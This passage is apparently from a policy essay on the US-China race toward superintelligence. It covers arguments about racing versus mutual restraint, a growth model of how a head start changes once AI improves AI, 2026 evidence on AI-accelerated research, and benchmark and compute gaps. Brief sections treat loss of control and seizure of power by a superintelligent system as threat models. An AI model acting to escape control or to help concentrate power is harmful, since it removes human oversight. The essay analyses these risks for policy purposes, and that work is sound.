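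Such an agreement would not need perfect inspection, because neither side would want to build superintelligence if it were fairly confident that the other was not. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its huge data centers. This looks optimistic, because the leading companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell. Better algorithms could also make smaller, less visible projects possible.

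The two governments would also have to agree roughly about the danger. A president who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 will see an ordinary arms race where one who thinks it is much higher sees a reason to stop. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, therefore distinguishes racing from being in a situation that rewards it. Countries competing to build AI first is not evidence that winning would benefit them, just as cities competing to bring in the largest wooden horse would not be evidence that the horses contain treasure.

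### If alignment is easier than MIRI thinks

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that researchers may learn to align superintelligence before anyone builds it. In that case the argument fails, and which country builds superintelligence could matter a great deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo is more hopeful than MIRI, but he also argues against racing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but won't have enough at the present pace. He proposes that the United States and China agree to slow down, and that each verify that the other is doing so.

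Solving alignment would answer only part of the other two arguments. It would greatly reduce the danger of losing control, but rivals could still attack an obedient American system while it was being built, and a few Americans could still use it to seize power. Solving alignment could also make the race harder to stop. In Grace's game, a safety breakthrough that cut the chance of destruction from 50 to 20 percent would raise the expected payoff of building alone from −1 to 5, so each side would want to build even if the other refrained.

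### Whether a careful leader would be safer

Supporters of an American lead can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and argue that the danger is why a careful country should be ahead. Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *Situational Awareness*, where he says the leading country could use part of its lead for safety work.

Whether this answers Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how long alignment takes. An eighteen-month lead could be decisive if the remaining work takes a year, but of little use if it takes thirty. They think developers are so far from understanding their systems that extra care by one developer would not be enough.

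The reply addresses Katzke and Futerman's worry about losing control, but it strengthens their argument about war. A lead large enough to allow a long safety delay is also large enough to frighten China, while a lead small enough for China to feel secure leaves the United States little time to spare.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the leader would use its time well. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. This objection applies to a particular government, and a later one might be more careful. *Winning Arms Races* raises a problem that any government would face after winning. If rivals are only a year or two behind, the leader must either stop them or let them build superintelligences of their own. Stopping them might require the kind of coercion that Aschenbrenner's deal was meant to avoid.

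### If only one side holds back

The remaining reply is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build the same thing slightly later. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because an American pause alone would only delay the danger. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban and says that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough.

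The objection is much weaker against Katzke and Futerman, who propose mutual restraint and admit that a state might reasonably race without it. Rendall and colleagues would add that China's speed isn't fixed, since an American race could persuade it to hurry. They don't show that China would stay slow if the United States held back, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to improve their models anyway.

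Some safety measures don't require a pause. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that concern about safety affects America's position too little to matter, and might even improve it. That would answer people who oppose ordinary safety rules because of China, but it doesn't show that America could stop without falling behind.

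A country can also reduce the danger from a rival that refuses to slow down. Grace describes a model in which the rival does no safety work, and a player who works only on safety gives up any chance of winning. Half of that player's safety work also benefits the rival. Even if an unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the player does best by working only on safety, because a safer rival is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result could change if the rival ignored the research or had much worse values. Sharing such work has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments have the same reason to share alignment methods, since no country gains when its rival loses control.

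## Whether a head start grows or shrinks once AI improves AI

A laboratory six months ahead today could be out of reach in two years, or barely ahead. Bostrom's example of cyclists and Kokotajlo's example of cars show that a lead can stay the same in time while growing in distance. How much the distance grows depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements.

### A simple growth equation

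Researchers often describe this feedback with one equation:

Ȧ = kA^r

Here A measures how capable AI is, Ȧ (read "A dot") is the rate at which A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, so whenever A doubles, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress. If r is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. If r is 2, AI that is twice as good improves four times as fast.

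Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, half a year later. The lag in time never changes. But the leader's capability divided by the follower's always equals the factor by which the leader has grown in the past six months, so this ratio can rise or fall:

- If r is below 1, the leader's percentage growth slows down and the ratio shrinks toward 1. With r = ½, capability grows with the square of time. Two years after starting from almost nothing, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower. After ten years, it is only 1.1 times as capable.
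- If r is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a leader with a six-month lead always has about 2.4 times the follower's efficiency, because 2.4 is roughly the square root of 6.
- If r is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, because the leader's percentage growth keeps rising.

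With r = 2, the equation would make capability infinite on a certain date, and capability is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. When the leader has two years left, the follower has two and a half, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. With six months left, the leader is twice as capable, and with about 18 days left (0.05 years, against 0.55 for the follower), it is 11 times as capable. Most of the gap therefore opens near the end, and a follower could look close behind until shortly before it fell far behind.

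### Where r comes from

Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how this exponent arises from a standard model of economic growth. In the version that economists apply to AI, A is efficiency, the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on two numbers.

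The first, λ (lambda), measures how much the extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many usually get less than twice as much done. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 1.74.

The other number, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate a team of the same size can achieve falls to 71 percent of what it was.

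The exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, is 1.3 with these values, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23 percent. If β were 1 instead, r would be 0.8, and each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 13 percent. So the leader's relative advantage grows if λ is larger than β. In the reply to Thorstad, the explosive case corresponds to an r of about 1.4 and the non-explosive case to an r of about 0.4.

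Ord points out that this model covers AI becoming cheaper to run, and so more plentiful, but not AI becoming more intelligent. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since developers could make AI both cheaper and more intelligent.

How large a gap looks also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one whether the players are rated 1,000 and 1,400 or 3,000 and 3,400. The ratio of the ratings falls from 1.4 to 1.13, but the weaker player is no more likely to win. A shrinking ratio on an AI benchmark could mislead in the same way. Judging whether a follower is catching up requires looking at what the leader can do that the follower can't.

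### Why the curve would not reach infinity

The equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI company develops a better model, uses it for research, and builds the next model from the results. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and argues that it matters more than most earlier models of AI progress implied.

If every generation takes three months, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit before it, so the generations must shrink quickly enough that their total length is finite. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, then one year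 because they now think twice as fast, then six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If the generations instead took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, because training a model or making a chip takes some minimum amount of time. He concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. In a continuous model, such growth requires a rather special equation, such as one where Ȧ is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, but it is the normal form of very fast growth when each generation takes some minimum time.

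The correction makes the figure of 11 in the earlier example doubtful. If each generation takes three months, a new one may not arrive in the last 18 days, and the smooth curve is no longer realistic by then.

It gives a follower little protection, however. In a model with r = 2 and fixed three-month generations, where each generation adds half the square of the current capability, a leader starting from 1 reaches 1.5, 2.6, 6.1, 24 and then 324. A follower six months behind is always two generations back, so the leader is about 9 times as capable after four generations and about 53 times as capable after five. The ratio keeps growing, though it never becomes infinite.

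Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might pass through several phases. The growth equation determines what happens to a six-month lead in each phase.

| Phase | Growth | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| People do nearly all the research | Steady exponential | Constant |
| AI does more of it and generations get shorter | Faster than exponential | Grows |
| AI does all of it, but generations can't get any shorter | Steady exponential, much faster than before | Constant at a much higher level |
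| AI approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or data | Levels off | Shrinks toward 1 |

If full automation made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. At the old rate of sixfold a year, that would raise the ratio between leader and follower from 2.4 to almost 7,800. But the follower would reach the final plateau only six months after the leader, if nobody stopped it. The head start would therefore give the leader an enormous but temporary advantage. That is enough for Bostrom's argument if the leader can use it to make its position permanent.

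### What shorter generations would do to a rival

A rival six months behind the leader is 2 generations behind if each generation of AI takes three months, but 13 generations behind if each takes two weeks. If each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the leader is 2.25 times as capable as its rival in the first case and about 195 times as capable in the second, although the lag is six months in both.

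This comparison assumes that a two-week generation improves capability as much as a three-month one. If each shorter generation improved capability by only about 6.4 percent, 13 of them would again leave the leader about 2.25 times as capable. Ord gives a reason to expect smaller gains from shorter generations. Some feedback loops in AI research take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the work, so their gains will probably run out unless the slower ones also advance.

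A rival can therefore learn little from a change in average generation time unless it also knows how much each generation improves. Ord still suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Outsiders could then see whether the slow parts of the loop were getting faster.

### When followers can copy

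The analysis so far assumes that the follower discovers everything for itself. When the leader's discoveries spread to the follower, the lag shortens. In the example with two-week generations, cutting the lag from six months to two would reduce the leader's advantage from about 195-fold to about fivefold.

But copying takes time as well. Suppose a follower always needs two months to learn what the leader has done and reproduce it. If the leader's generations shorten from two weeks to three days, the leader completes about 20 generations in those two months instead of 4, and the gap grows from fivefold to more than 3,000-fold. To keep the gap from growing, the follower has to speed up its copying as much as the leader speeds up its research. AI might help with this, since an AI that is good at research should also be good at working out how a rival's product functions.

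The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best work to itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company can also keep a strong model for its own use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an unreleased Anthropic system, Model 2, that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. He suggests that one possible reason for holding it back is worry that it would speed up others.

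Followers can use a leader's public models in their own research. If every company has access to the same models for research, AI speeds up the whole industry. But if a company keeps its best models to itself, more of its progress comes from inside the company, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument requires. The growth equation alone can't show which will happen.

The follower may also have fewer chips than the leader. It would then take longer to make the same advances, and its lag would grow even when measured in months.

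### Bottlenecks

Even if AI could do everything that human researchers do, progress might not keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would. The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. In its model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, which means r is above 1 in the growth equation.

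Several shortages could weaken this loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use a lot of compute. A company with a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred large experiments at a time might gain little from adding another million. The AI researchers themselves also run on chips, and the next model needs enough good data. If AI lacks some human skill, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing, the number of people who have it will limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that new algorithms have tended to help most in large training runs, so a company that stopped expanding its training compute might not benefit fully from them.

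If AI improves some parts of AI development much more than others, progress could speed up only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only from 100 to 50.5. Further improvements to that process can't quite double overall efficiency unless the other process improves too. A leader might pull ahead during the spurt, then be held back by the second process while its rivals catch up.

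AI might also improve mainly at work whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up code. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all useful abilities. A laboratory could then move far ahead at optimizing algorithms while its lead in, say, managing a military campaign grew much less.

Money can ease some bottlenecks. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. This loop can run inside a single company long before AI changes the growth of whole economies, and it helps whichever company has the most customers. But it is slower than the loop in which AI improves algorithms, because it requires building data centers.

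### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. That would put r below 1, so a leader's relative advantage would shrink if inputs such as chips and staff stopped growing.

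The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. If inputs have grown faster without a matching increase in progress, the threshold is higher.

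### The evidence of 2026

Companies have reported much faster research since the summer. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues recount. This shows how much more the company relies on AI, but not how much faster its research became. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI tends to make code easier to produce, so people may write more of it.

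Researchers' reports of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This difference is relevant to r because running more experiments helps only if some of them are worth running.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI.

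METR reached a similar conclusion that month after eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

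Even a doubling of the pace of progress would make a given lead matter more. If efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, it would grow 36-fold, and a six-month lead would mean a 6-fold advantage in efficiency instead of a 2.4-fold one.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that the doubling would imply a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Those improvements depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, work has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when progress is faster, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report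 an increase of about twelve times. Cotra adds that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A weak point in this chain is the assumption that nothing else changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Ten times as much labor alone would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, but ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and the final training of a model are separate uses of chips.

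If Tadepalli is right, r may be below 1 even though progress has doubled in speed, because the acceleration depends on a growing supply of chips. A follower without such a supply would still fall behind, but because it lacked chips.

Companies also differ. FutureSearch notes that, according to Google's model card, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. The companies use different definitions, so this doesn't prove that Google is behind. But if AI speeds up some laboratories much more than others, even the assumption that a follower takes the same path a little later would be wrong.

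### Open-ended research

In many tests over the past year, AI agents have made progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues from two case studies that open-ended research is harder for them. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

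These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. An AI that can't find a promising idea can still write the code to test one, run it overnight and fix whatever breaks. People would then supply the ideas and test many more of them. But the feedback would still depend partly on the number of good human researchers, which grows slowly. If AI could also supply the ideas, that limit would disappear, and r might rise quickly. These are only two cases, and models have improved since, so they are better evidence of what AI lacked in mid-2026 than of when it will gain that ability.

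### What would settle r

The most useful evidence would come from inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Researchers could use these figures to separate the effect of better AI from that of more chips.

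An even better test would be an experiment in which a company gives randomly chosen teams more compute, more AI labor, or a newer model, and compares how much useful progress each makes. If a newer model scored one point higher on the capabilities index and made teams 20 percent more productive with the same chips and staff, the feedback would be above the 15 percent threshold. Such an experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

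Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a process can keep producing better AI agents without getting better at producing improvements. Rising benchmark scores could come from such a process. To estimate r, researchers would have to measure whether each new model makes the next improvement easier to find.

Even a precise measurement of r would not show that it will stay the same. Ord notes that growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months might look like the approach to an asymptote but need not lead to one. A value below 1 today also does not rule out an explosion later, because a bottleneck could disappear. Predicting whether capability will ever grow without limit would require knowing r at every future level of capability.

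Governments and rival laboratories need to know less than that. A follower six months behind needs to know how much the leader will improve over the next few six-month periods. A value of r measured this year would be a reasonable guide to the next period but a much poorer guide to the one after it, especially if AI had begun to find its own ideas by then.

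## How far ahead the leaders are, and whether a lead can be kept

Researchers can estimate a lead by checking how long ago the leader's models scored as well as the follower's do now, by running their own new tests, or by counting each side's chips. Scores and tests measure how good the AI is today, while chip counts are a better guide to how fast each side can improve it. Most recent estimates put China's best models three to eight months behind America's. The top American companies are closer together than that.

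### The top companies

The leading company's closest rival is probably another American company, so a system would have to leave that rival behind before it could rule alone. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score rose by 14 points a year. At that rate, the four points between Google and Anthropic amounted to about three and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlapped, so Google may not have been ahead.

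By mid-2026, which company led depended on the task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was much better at turning known software flaws into working attacks (57 percent to 41 percent). GPT-5.5 was slightly better at hacking puzzles (71 percent to 66 percent), and the two were nearly equal at rewriting programs in another programming language. An average score hides these differences, and a company that is behind on average could still be ahead in the ability a rival most fears.

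Other American companies are further behind, so being American and very rich evidently isn't enough to keep a company at the frontier. Amazon took 177 days to match the level of Claude Fable 5 on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the same index, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI took 93 days to reach the level of a proprietary American model.

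### Why a gap of 3 percent can be half a year

Many reports that China is closing the gap with the US give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University reported in its annual AI Index in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

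These percentages are hard to interpret. As Rogelberg (2026) notes, the Stanford report used scores from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena ratings work like chess ratings. If the leader's rating was about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means voters preferred its answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small difference, but voters mostly ask everyday questions, so they may not notice which model is better at a week of difficult engineering.

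A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. In December 2025, DeepSeek's best model had 145 points on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 had 152, a gap of about 5 percent. Adding 100 points to every score would cut the gap to 3 percent without changing either model. The frontier was gaining 14 points a year, so the 7-point gap was equivalent to about six months of progress.

Estimates in months avoid this problem. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It later estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

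The lag may have shrunk mainly because the leaders sped up and the followers kept pace, not because the followers got closer in ability. The four-month lag came with an average gap of 8 points, about the same as DeepSeek's 7-point gap behind GPT-5.2 in December. If the frontier gained 8 points in four months, it would be moving at 24 points a year, much faster than the earlier 14. The frontier moves in jumps, so these averages need not fit together exactly.

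### Government tests

Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained for well-known tests. CAISI therefore runs its own evaluations, some with unpublished questions. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solve which tasks. It then looks for the American model with the same ability and compares release dates.

By this method, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. The detailed scores, in percent, show why people can disagree so much about the gap.

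| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All the models score close to perfect on the first two tests, so those scores no longer show which is better. GLM-5.2 falls far behind only on the harder tests, so someone who averaged just the easy ones would conclude that China had caught up.

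CAISI's evaluations have weaknesses too. The agency belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, and its estimate of the lag depends on which tests it chooses. It also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare what developers can build, but ordinary customers could not use those versions. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in the test on software attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a better American model with its safeguards on.

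The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar estimates for hacking alone. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap has stayed roughly the same since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as a June model from Anthropic at breaking into three simulated networks, and neither model got through the hardest one.

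### The claim that China caught up in July

The boldest claims that the American lead had shrunk followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July. Some experts had put the lead at three years or more in 2022, but Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that it had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Alibaba, which had also just released a new model, owns Chow's newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional belief that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above Kimi K3.

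Moonshot's own results were less clear. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot could choose which benchmarks to publish, so these counts probably favor Kimi.

A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models at hacking, scoring 32.2 percent overall against their average of 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). So Kimi K3 may have been weeks behind as a product for coding and office work but many months behind in hacking, which has military uses. In early December, its successor had a score of about 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, still 11 to 12 points below the leading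 closed models, EconoTimes reported.

### What the compute gap implies

China is much further behind in chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an October analysis for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this would make the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI, because research can't be divided perfectly among more machines and AI workers.

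The last two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute (an exponent of about 0.5), since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. If the exponent is wrong, the same chips would speed up research by much more or much less. The table shows how far a company with fewer chips would be behind its rival after a year if the two started level, kept a constant pace and never learned from each other.

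| Exponent | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 2.6 times | 19 months |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 30 months |

The exponent could be lower than 0.5 if progress depends mostly on a few good human ideas. It could rise as AI takes over more of the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. In the model Tadepalli used, progress is 1.8 times as fast with 3.5 times the compute for experiments, and 3.5 times as fast if there is also 3.5 times the AI labor.

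With an exponent of 0.5, China's lag should have grown by most of a year every year. Instead it has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023. Perhaps the compute gap used to be smaller, or Chinese companies get more out of each chip. It may also be harder to make discoveries than to follow. But much of the difference probably comes from Chinese companies learning what American ones have already found.

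Parrack's main conclusion is that America has room to pace its AI development, because its real advantage is its chips rather than a few months of research. An American company could match a Chinese one's research speed with under a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security. This holds for any exponent relating compute to research speed, if both companies use compute equally well and have equally capable AI, but the exponent determines how much speed the American company gives up. At 0.25, cutting its research compute to the Chinese level would slow it only a little, while at 1 it would fall from 3.5 times its rival's speed to the same speed.

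A larger stock of chips can also run more AI workers. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. If three American companies each matched it, the figure would be 15. The United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

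Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while America could not. This is a serious worry because, if the leading Chinese company has less than about 29 percent of China's compute, a national project that used all of it would have more than the leading American company. The 9-to-1 advantage would help only if the American government or several American companies pooled their compute too.

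American AI companies also earn more, which lets them buy more chips. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

### How a lead leaks

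Some of what the leaders know spreads because they publish it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the industry has used it since. Even a secret method can be easier to rediscover once people know it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scores higher on Epoch's index than o1-mini, the smaller of those first models. DeepSeek published its method and weights, so American companies could learn from them in turn.

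A follower can also train its model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it helped. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other work. American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may also have put less effort into hacking.

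If followers depend heavily on distillation, they can't easily overtake the leader and will slow down when the leader does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make this point in favor of slowing American development. If America slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The more China's progress depends on America's, the less of its lead America would lose by slowing down.

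Hiring mainly narrows the gaps between American companies. Employees who join a rival still know which of their old company's experiments failed. California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid such moves, and people can change jobs within San Francisco without moving house. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta tried to catch up in 2025 by hiring researchers from its competitors.

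Theft could close a gap much faster. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights, although a successful thief would have reason to keep quiet. Weights are easy to carry. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state, and calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if China could take it overnight.

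A thief would get the model but would still lack the chips to run millions of copies and some of the knowledge needed to build the next one. With research 1.9 times as fast, the American company would be about five months ahead again after half a year. A single theft would therefore set the company back only temporarily, but a spy who could copy the weights twice a year would keep the thief less than six months behind indefinitely.

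Smuggling reduces the compute gap. According to Stewart, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $80,000 to $150,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The mismatch resembles known smuggling cases but doesn't prove that smuggling occurred.

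Legal chip sales can also reduce the lead. Rendall and colleagues noted that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If such sales halved the leading American company's compute advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, its speed advantage would fall from 1.9 times to 1.3 times, assuming an exponent of 0.5. Stricter rules would increase the advantage. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on computing might delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027.

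### Whether the leaks would stop

Most of these leaks pass through people or products, and an intelligence explosion could involve fewer of both. If AI did nearly all the research, perhaps a few dozen employees would need to know how the newest system worked, so rivals would have few people worth hiring. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give competitors no answers to distill. Companies would also largely stop publishing results. Anthropic already withholds information about its progress that it thinks could speed up others. And if new models arrived every few weeks, a stolen secret might be obsolete by the time it reached a rival.

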